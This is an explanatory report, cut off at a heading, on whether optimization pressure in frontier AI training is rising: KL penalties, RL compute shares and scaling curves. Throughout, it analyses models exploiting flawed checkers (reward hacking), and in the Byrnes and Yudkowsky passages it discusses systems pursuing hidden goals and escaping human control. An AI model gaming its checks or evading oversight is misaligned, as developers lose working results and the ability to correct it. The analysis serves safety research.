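# Is optimization pressure growing in frontier AI training and deployment?

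## What is optimization pressure, and what keeps a trained model close to its starting point?

Optimization pressure is how strongly a training or selection process favors the highest-scoring behavior, regardless of what else that behavior involves. Companies that build large language models apply it when they score a model's attempts at a task and then adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The amount of pressure matters because no score covers everything its designer cares about. Light pressure mostly improves behavior the model already had, while heavy pressure also leads the model to exploit scoring mistakes and take shortcuts that nobody intended.

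Researchers often describe current language models as local, meaning that they stay close to the behavior of the model that training started from and do not search all possible behavior for the highest score. Four trends may be weakening this tendency: more reinforcement learning relative to earlier training, weaker penalties for leaving the starting point, longer tasks, and agents (models that take actions through software tools) that work with less human checking. The evidence for how far each trend has gone is a mix of measurements, company claims and outside estimates.

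### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to do this from a very large body of data, and the resulting model continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares such a model with a finished assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model that has also been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

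Those later stages are called post-training, and Lambert divides them into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning typically uses a second network, called the reward model, to score the model's answers. Developers train the reward model on human comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as running a unit test or comparing the answer with a known one.

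Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of training that matters most here. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over what it will write or do next. In classical RL the policy starts out random. Lambert's example is a thermostat that switches its heater on and off at random until it learns which pattern keeps the room at 70°F. A language model can already write essays and code when RL begins. Most of its behavior was in place before the first reward, which is why it is worth keeping the model close to its starting point.

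Developers usually keep a frozen copy of that starting point, called the reference model, and measure drift against it. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier RL checkpoint, which has already drifted from the instruction-tuned model.

### The penalty on distance

The standard way to hold a policy near its reference is to charge it for leaving. The training objective becomes:

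maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π produces, r the reward and π_ref the reference model. KL is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the penalty per nat. For a single prompt, the divergence is the sum, over all responses, of π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Because the sum is weighted by the trained model's probabilities, the penalty is large when the trained model often gives responses that the reference almost never gave, and small when it only stops giving responses that the reference often gave. Lambert describes much of the research on this kind of training as the study of how to use a "KL budget".

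This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. To see why, note that dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimize, the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. That average equals the KL divergence between π and this distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average is smallest when π equals this distribution.

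The best policy is therefore the reference distribution reweighted by reward. A response with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero, however high its reward. For any two responses to the same prompt that have nonzero probability under the reference, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy equals the ratio under the reference times exp(difference in reward/β), because Z cancels.

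In a hypothetical programming task with a flawed automatic checker, the reference model fails with probability 0.899 (reward 0), solves the task honestly with probability 0.1 (reward 1), and exploits the flaw with probability 0.001 (reward 2).

| β | Fails | Honest | Exploit | Exploits per honest solution | KL from reference (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reference model | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |
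| 1 | 0.763 | 0.231 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.393 | 0.583 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 220 | 6.9 |

The ratio of exploits to honest solutions is 0.01 · exp(1/β), which exceeds one when β falls below about 0.22. The checker and the starting model are the same in every row, and only β, the penalty per nat of distance from the starting model, changes. Making a one-in-a-thousand response nearly certain moves the model about 6.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 1,000). At β = 1, the penalty for that move is 6.9 units of reward, which is more than the maximum gain of 2. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69.

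Now suppose the exploit and the honest solution earn the same reward, as they would if the reward depended only on passing a unit test. Then the ratio stays at 0.01 for any positive β. Both become more common in the same proportion as failures disappear, with exploits rising from 0.001 toward 0.01. If β is zero, as when a developer removes the penalty, the objective favors neither, and the ratio depends on the path training takes. On a harder task, the reference might find the honest solution only once in 100,000 attempts but still find the exploit once in 1,000. Exploits would then outnumber honest solutions 100 to 1 at equal reward, for any positive β.

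The formula describes an endpoint that real training runs don't reach. RL learns from batches of the model's own attempts, so it cannot reinforce an exploit that the model has not yet produced. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of producing the exploit, a hundred attempts will include it about 10% of the time, and a thousand attempts about 63%. The reward is also usually a proxy, an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and optimizing hard for it can make the real result worse.

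### Four restraints

A trained model might stay close to its starting point for at least four reasons: the penalty, the limited search during training, short tasks, and human checking. Each of the four trends weakens one of these restraints.

When developers raise the share of RL relative to pretraining, they increase the amount of reward-driven search. A longer run has more chances to find rare strategies and more updates to reinforce them. Search can also happen after training, as in best-of-n, where a system draws many answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Lambert points out that best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, yet one can still measure how far the selected answers are from the reference.

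Developers can weaken the penalty on distance by lowering β, updating the reference model during training, or removing the penalty entirely. How far the model moves then depends much more on the length of the run, whereas under a strong penalty, extra training moves the policy toward an endpoint that β has already fixed.

Short tasks also restrain a model. In the standard setup for human feedback, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one response, and the response doesn't affect the next prompt, so the model has little room to plan. When a task runs over many steps and the reward depends on how it ends, each action changes what the model faces next, and the score gives little information about how the model reached the result. Small changes in the probability of each step also compound. If training makes each of 100 steps in a sequence 5% more likely than it was under the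 reference model, the whole sequence becomes about 130 times more likely.

Human review before an output takes effect limits what a bad output can do and can catch exploits that the automatic scoring missed, but it does not change the policy. More autonomous agents act without this review, which matters even for a model that has not drifted. The reference model in the example exploits its checker once in a thousand attempts, so it would produce about ten exploits if it ran unattended on 10,000 such tasks, with no further training.

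### What does training on reward install?

If all four restraints loosen, some writers expect the same kind of system with stronger habits, including some bad ones. Others expect that the system will at some point start choosing its actions by their consequences, and will find strategies that nobody demonstrated or rewarded.

The best-known text on the local side is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He argues that RL will not generally produce one, because reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, training strengthens the robot's routines for recognizing and carrying trash. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because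 they played no part in earning the reward.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training does not necessarily produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue fitness as such. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, every update that favors reaching the goal equally favors reaching red things. Turner notes that the textbook theorems guaranteeing convergence to a reward-maximizing policy assume far more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive.

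That last point connects his case to the first restraint, since wider exploration is one result of more RL. In a 2023 note, he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from scored attempts, and named PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Lambert lists both among the algorithms for training language models, so the limit does not exclude language models. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

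Turner's argument is probably weakest on pretraining, and he wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed it. Unlike a robot that starts training with no concept of reward, a language model has been pretrained on text about reward, graders and RL before its first scored attempt, so thoughts about them may already be present for training to strengthen.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) disputes a related inference, that training will probably produce a model with hidden aims because many possible models with hidden aims would score well. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained a network on 992 problems in four-digit addition. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most other sums wrong, yet trained networks learn to add. In another, researchers deliberately built networks that were near perfect on their training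 data and no better than chance on other data. The settings of these networks were often close to those of good ones, yet ordinary training still reached 98.5% accuracy on new data. So training does not pick at random from all the models that score well. This is evidence against the inference, but it comes from supervised learning, where the score and the right answer coincide. It doesn't rule out that training against a flawed checker would find a trick that beats the checker on every task, because such a trick also generalizes.

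Belrose and Pope expect a trained model to have a collection of heuristics triggered by particular contexts rather than a stored goal, and they doubt that even explicit search inside a system would change this. They give the example of a hospital planner that asks a language model for N possible operation plans, has a classifier estimate the odds that each leads to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. They compare the classifier to a Bayesian update on the language model's prior, which is close to what exp(reward/β) does to the reference model. If N is very large, they expect plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, but not plans to blackmail the administration. They predict a useless hospital, which is a serious failure but not the one that worries the other side.

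Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepts much of this for systems like today's. He calls training on human feedback just a fine-tuning step and thinks most of a language model's inclinations come from pretraining. A pretrained model outputs the text it predicts will come next, without any desire being involved. If the most powerful future systems are trained the same way, he finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible, along with many of the pessimistic ones.

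Byrnes does not expect them to keep it. He has in mind a system closer to a brain, with desires separate from its expectations, that learns by reinforcement and keeps changing its own weights while it works on a problem. A frozen reference model would be a poor way to keep such a system close to its starting point, because the system never stops learning. Pope and Belrose had argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, would dismantle any circuitry for a secret plan, because that circuitry could be used to improve performance instead. Byrnes answers that people keep secret desires for years without their brains overwriting them, and he suspects that brain-like systems would edit desires with a cruder method than gradient descent.

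Byrnes's argument is mainly about what people will choose to build. Someone who wants to make better solar cells, win a war or get very rich has reason to want an AI that wants the same thing and pursues it by working out which steps lead to it, finding unexpected solutions and using new tools. Byrnes expects a capable enough system to escape human control if this desire is stronger than its habits of obedience, because human control gets in the way of almost any goal. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) adds that such a system could come out of language-model research and still differ systematically from today's models.

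Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares go further. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes their view, they hold that training methods like current ones will produce minds with preferences very different from human ones, and that once these minds are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Like Turner, they reason from evolution. Turner takes it as proof that selecting for something need not produce an agent that pursues it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the same gap that developers can't count on getting what they train for. Neither argument requires an AI that craves reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes names the evolution analogy as one of three points that make him less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Another is how far an advanced system would have consequentialist preferences, which are about how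 the world turns out rather than how the system itself acts.

These positions imply different things about stronger RL. If Turner, Belrose and Pope are right, more RL should entrench whatever earned reward in training, including bad tricks, and those tricks should resemble the ones the scoring failed to catch. The model should not come to prefer getting reward without doing the task. If the strong-search view is right, pretraining should explain less and less of what models do, and heavily trained systems should pursue results even in situations where training never rewarded the method they use. Byrnes allows for plenty of good behavior before that happens. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* includes among its topics post-training with verifiable rewards as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, and the interviewer had sought him out because the newest version of Claude Code,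 Anthropic's coding agent, was so capable and still friendly. Good behavior from present models is therefore weak evidence against his forecast, though it is stronger evidence against a claim that current methods are already enough to produce what he forecasts.

Observing reward hacking is not enough to decide between the two views, because a model that games a test out of habit can write the same code as one that reasons about the grader. The views seem to differ on exploits that the reference model would almost never produce. In the three-response example, suppose the reference model's chance of finding the exploit is one in a trillion. By the formula, a β of 0.03 would still make exploits outnumber honest solutions by about 3,000 to 1 at the optimum, but a policy that learns only from its own attempts would need about a trillion attempts to find the exploit once. On the local view, the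 exploit therefore stays out of reach in practice, while on the strong-search view, a model that can work out how its checker operates does not have to find it by chance.

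## How much training compute goes into reinforcement learning, and can its share keep growing?

Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute to pretrain a language model as for all of post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the resources behind AI models. With so little compute, reinforcement learning (RL) could not search much. Several developers have since increased their RL compute tenfold or more from one model to the next, and two companies claim that their RL or post-training used at least as much compute as pretraining.

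Computation, or compute, can be measured in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. FLOP counts arithmetic operations, GPU-hours count the time chips spend on the training run, and dollars also depend on the price of that time. The same run can look several times larger in one unit than in another.

### What companies and analysts have reported

The best-known early estimate is Ege Erdil's for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Erdil put its RL phase at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and $1 million, with about 2 trillion generated tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this is roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. Epoch AI also noted that leading laboratories were often spending tens of millions of dollars on pretraining at the time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues,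 2025) reports DeepSeek's own, lower figure for R1-Zero, a sister model, as 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute.

OpenAI's launch video for o3 in April 2025 included a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. It shows o3 with ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1. The presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI interprets it as RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training compute would probably have failed almost every problem.

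xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in July 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute it had used before. The Information reported the claim as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. R&D World credited xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba with something different, ten times more RL compute than any rival model. xAI gave no absolute number for either. Its launch video did include a chart that draws RL and pretraining at about the same size, which Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), reproduces. Ord, who works at Oxford, thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

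DeepSeek's next disclosure, the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly to too little post-training compute. It puts DeepSeek's own post-training budget at more than 10% of pretraining cost. The highest ratios come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains coding agents on top of existing models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported that post-training had used more compute than the pretraining of the underlying model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) put the share of compute going to "additional training and RL" at 85%.

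| Date | Model | Figure | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before Sept 2024 | Most language models | Post-training about 1% of pretraining | Outside estimate (Epoch AI) |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | RL about $1 million, or 20% of pretraining cost | Outside estimate (Epoch AI) |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining | Company figure, as Khatri and colleagues give it |
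| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | RL 140,000 GPU-hours, under 1% of pretraining | Company figure for hours; percentage from Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | RL under 0.01% of pretraining | Outside estimate (Epoch AI) |
| Apr 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Ten times o1 | Company chart; Epoch AI infers that it shows RL |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | RL ten times Grok 3, "at pretraining scale" | Company statement |
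| Late 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training over 10% of pretraining cost | Company statement |
| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Post-training over 100% of pretraining | Company statement |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 85% of compute in further training and RL | Company statement |

The rows show a clear increase, although nobody outside the companies has audited any of them. Because they measure different things, the size of the increase is much less clear.

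### Why the percentages do not line up

"Post-training" can include work that involves no reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained its previous model. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, continued pretraining it on a large body of mostly code, and then began RL. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, so its 85% probably includes a good deal of ordinary next-token prediction. DeepSeek also continued pretraining, on about 944 billion tokens, but treats that as a stage before post-training. In post-training, it used RL to train a specialist model for each of several domains, used the specialists to write training data for the final model, and ran RL on that model as well.

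RL's percentage depends just as much on the base model's training compute. If the other 15% of Composer 2.5's compute is Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor added nearly six times as much. A company can reach that ratio without an enormous budget if it buys or borrows a base model and trains it for one purpose. Nvidia used more GPU-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra than DeepSeek used on R1-Zero, but it started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's RL share was therefore about 0.4%, compared with DeepSeek's 3.75%.

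RL also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. During pretraining, a chip can process every position in a known text at once. During RL, the model has to write its attempts one token at a time before the developer updates the weights, and the chips spend much of that writing time waiting for data from memory. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed and RL 5–20%. Its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%.

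R1-Zero's RL took 3.75% of the chip time but may have been closer to 1% of the arithmetic. DeepSeek's H800 chips can each perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 5–20% of that speed, 100,000 chip-hours yield between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is about 0.6–2.4% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3. Erdil's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 is more than 100,000 H800-hours could deliver even at full speed. R1 and R1-Zero came from different training runs, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap this large is a reason to treat the $1 million figure as a rough guess.

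GPU counts also omit some of the computing that RL for agents requires. Cursor runs its RL attempts inside simulated computers, each with its own files and tools. Each cluster runs hundreds of thousands of these simulated computers on ordinary processors. The company also rents separate GPU clusters in the United States and Europe just to generate the attempts.

A low percentage can also leave out RL done on other models. Before a short RL stage, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both of those source models had already been trained with RL, so a figure like Phi-4-reasoning's, at under 0.01%, understates how much reward influenced the model's behavior. The percentages also leave out failed experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's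 $5 billion research compute budget in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax.

### Pretraining is improving again

RL's share also depends on pretraining, about which OpenAI released unusual data in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models, partly to support shared limits on development. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training.

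| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 45% |
| Model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% |

The right-hand column is exp(−log-perplexity), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. It is a geometric mean over the tokens in code, many of which are nearly certain and a few of which are very hard to guess.

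Pachocki describes pretraining as the step that creates a model's abilities, with RL and other techniques drawing them out afterwards. The history of his own metric doesn't quite fit that description. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on it as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Epoch AI, working from outside OpenAI, had reached a similar conclusion in September 2025. It estimated that the new RL methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get the same performance, so OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 very likely used less total training compute than GPT-4.5.

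Log-perplexity then began falling with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and describes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Pachocki attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and larger compute investments, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data. A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could cause such an artifact, and OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so if the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will show a score about 11% higher. GPT-4's 0.91 would become 1.01. If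 OpenAI did not correct for this, its pretraining improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the flat stretch suggests, which weakens the case that post-training accounted for nearly all the improvement. The tokenizer would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

Code might explain some of the drop. When Cursor continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, the model's loss on Cursor's own codebase fell steadily. A developer that puts more code into pretraining should therefore see a better score on internal code, even if its model has not improved as much at anything else. The only outside comparison comes from Microsoft, which uses the same tokenizer and ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set with permission. The model scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's numbers are therefore not peculiar to its own models, but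 Microsoft's single result does not test the shape of the curve over time.

### Is RL's share still rising?

RL's share of training compute cannot keep rising for long at its 2025 speed, even if a developer holds pretraining compute fixed and multiplies RL compute by ten at each step.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | RL's share of the total | Total compute, relative to pretraining alone | Increase in the total |
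| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 91% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 99% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by less than a tenth. Ord uses these numbers to illustrate how little extra compute the step from o1 to o3 may have needed. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

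RL compute grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that if it kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs in perhaps a year, probably by 2026. Its growth would then have to slow to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold per year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well. In September 2025, Epoch AI repeated the point and estimated that the fast growth would last not much more than another year.

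Judging by company claims, the forecast has held up on timing. xAI reported RL at pretraining scale in July 2025, and Cursor reported using more compute for post-training than for pretraining in February 2026. Checking whether growth then fell to fourfold would take two absolute RL figures from one developer, both from after RL had caught up with pretraining, and the table has no such pair. Cursor's 20-fold increase in a few months, from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5, is weak evidence against a slowdown, because Cursor was working well below the largest budgets in the industry and still had room to catch up.

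Developments in pretraining are at least consistent with the forecast. When RL used very little compute, a developer with limited chips had good reason to put everything into scaling it. That reason disappears once scaling RL tenfold takes about as much compute as scaling all of training tenfold, and OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again at roughly the time this should have happened. Cursor has also moved toward pretraining. After building several models on other developers' base models, it is training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name), using ten times more total compute.

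Better pretraining also makes RL more productive. Cursor's researchers tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They continued its pretraining with three different amounts of compute, briefly fine-tuned each version on examples, and then gave all three the same RL run. The versions that predicted code better earned more reward after the same number of RL steps. A developer that wants high reward therefore has reason to put compute into pretraining as well as RL.

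Pretraining and RL compute are probably both growing now, and RL's share may be rising slowly or not at all. This is an inference from the arithmetic, OpenAI's curve and Cursor's plans. A lower log-perplexity could come from better algorithms at the same compute, so it doesn't show how OpenAI divides its budget. If both are growing, RL's share has become a poor guide to optimization pressure. A tenfold increase in both would leave the share unchanged but produce ten times as much reward-driven search.

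### What more RL compute buys

Researchers have long been able to predict how pretraining loss will fall as compute grows. Khatri and colleagues tried to do the same for RL. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times the hours that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and on newer chips, and found that an S-shaped curve fits best:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the efficiency, and a higher B makes the curve steeper. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain requires multiplying compute by 81^(1/B), which is 81 when B is 1 and 9 when B is 2.

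Most of the runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, 1,000 of which were held back for testing. For each training problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, an automatic check scored them, and training made the solutions that beat the group's average more likely. To test the curve's predictions, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run and projected it to 100,000. The actual results followed the projection closely. The same method also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, when projecting from 16,000 GPU-hours to about 45,000. Repeated runs gave a margin of error of about 0.02 for the curve's ceiling.

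The flattening occurs because the model has fewer problems to learn from as it improves. If all 16 solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The researchers discarded these groups of solutions and permanently removed any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. To continue RL training, a developer needs new problems of the right difficulty. DeepSeek built more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. Epoch AI had named a shortage of good problems as one thing that could stop RL from scaling.

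Many popular refinements changed only the efficiency. In one comparison, replacing the researchers' preferred loss function (the formula that turns scores into weight updates) with a common alternative lowered the efficiency parameter B from 2.01 to 1.77. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain would then require multiplying compute by about 12 instead of about 9, while the ceiling would stay much the same.

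Other choices changed the ceiling itself. In an early version of the recipe, the software that generated solutions and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches also raised it, as did increasing the limit on solution length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, although the model learned more slowly at first with the longer limit. Model size made a very large difference too. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

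A ceiling of this kind applies to one recipe, model and set of problems, not to RL in general. More compute on an unchanged setup eventually adds very little reward, so developers who want more have to change the setup, most obviously by starting from a better pretrained model. It is unclear how far this applies to agents, because the study covered mathematics and some code, mostly with a single answer to a single prompt, and left tasks with many steps to future work.

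### Ord's exchange rate, and Epoch AI's objections

Ord compared RL with the other way of improving a reasoning model, letting it think longer. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At half the slope, the same gain requires twice as many factors of ten in compute, so Ord concludes that it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match 100 times more inference compute. That is a rough figure, since matching a 60-point gain at 33 points per factor of 100 would take about 4,300 times more RL compute.

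Ord then checked the rule against later models. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases by a factor of 10,000, which fits the rule. The rule also predicts that ten times more RL will improve performance as much as about three times more inference, since √10 is about 3.2. Ord finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is about the same, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL, though OpenAI has not confirmed one.

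Ord then extrapolates further. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and two earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute gives a similar improvement. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, it would have to grow a millionfold to deliver one GPT-sized jump. Ord estimates that by November 2025 RL had already grown about that much from a tiny base, while no more than doubling the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He calculates that a company at Grok 4's scale would have to replace every GPU in its data center with five new data centers and run them on five years of the world's electricity. He thought companies might be able to afford another 10-fold or 100-fold increase in RL, but no more.

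Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that if a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, more thinking is often the more efficient choice. But RL also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of thinking, so for those tasks extra thinking can't replace RL at any ratio. Ord also credits RL with making long chains of reasoning useful. For example, Anthropic's first reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as the model it probably came from. His ratio therefore applies to models that have already had a fair amount of RL, and it doesn't imply that one could skip RL and run a pretrained model for 100 times longer instead.

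The reply's main objection is that Ord took his slopes from a few points on charts whose axes have no numbers. OpenAI later released a version with relative numbers on the axes, which confirms the factor of 100 and partly answers the objection. But there are still few points, and nearly all of them come from one company and one type of test.

Epoch AI also expects RL's slope to have improved since, because RL was such a small part of the cost of o1 that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If RL's slope doubled and that of inference stayed the same, the two would be equal, and matching 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL instead of 10,000 times more. However, the experiments were far smaller than o1 or o3 and tested the model on problems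 like those it trained on, so they show that the slope can change but not what it is at the leading companies. Epoch AI advises taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt".

Ord also stresses that a company pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI counters that the price of any fixed level of ability falls by very roughly a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For example, to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost.

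Ord's argument about cost is stronger than his exchange rate, because it follows from simple arithmetic once RL is a large part of the budget. His view of the alternatives has held up least well. He wrote that pretraining had stalled and that RL was near its effective limit, which left inference as the only form of compute still worth scaling. If OpenAI's curve is right, the stall in pretraining ended within months, so Ord's wider argument depends partly on his doubts about that curve. Renewed progress in pretraining would also weaken the case for a ceiling on RL, since the same RL run produces larger gains when it starts from a better pretrained model.

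### Compute spent is not distance moved

A model trained with ten times the RL compute need not end up ten times further from its reference model, or even any further. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, and attempts at problems the model always or never solves leave it unchanged. The same number of attempts also takes more compute on a larger model. However, xAI says it made training six times more compute-efficient for Grok 4, so ten times the compute may have produced considerably more than ten times the learning.

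Cursor's engineers provide rare data on how much RL changes a model's weights. After each RL step, they send the updated model to the clusters that generate attempts, and to save time they send only the changes. For a model with about a trillion parameters, the changes compress to a few gigabytes, while a full copy at one byte per parameter would take about 1,000. Each step evidently changes the weights very little. But a long run has many steps, and a small change in weights can produce a large change in behavior, which KL divergence would measure but the size of the update would not.

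When a model nears its ceiling and its reward stops rising, further updates can still change how it reaches its answers unless something constrains them. Two developers could spend the same GPU-hours on the same base model, one with a strong KL penalty and one with none, and report the same share of compute for RL even if one model changed much more than the other.

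## Have developers weakened the penalty for leaving the reference model?

Developers that publish their methods have mostly weakened the KL penalty since the start of 2025, and several have removed it. They usually argue either that an automatic check needs less protection than a learned reward did, or that the model scores better with more freedom. The experiments behind these choices mostly measure test scores and training stability, and rarely measure whether the penalty keeps a model from exploiting a flawed reward.

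### What the penalty was for

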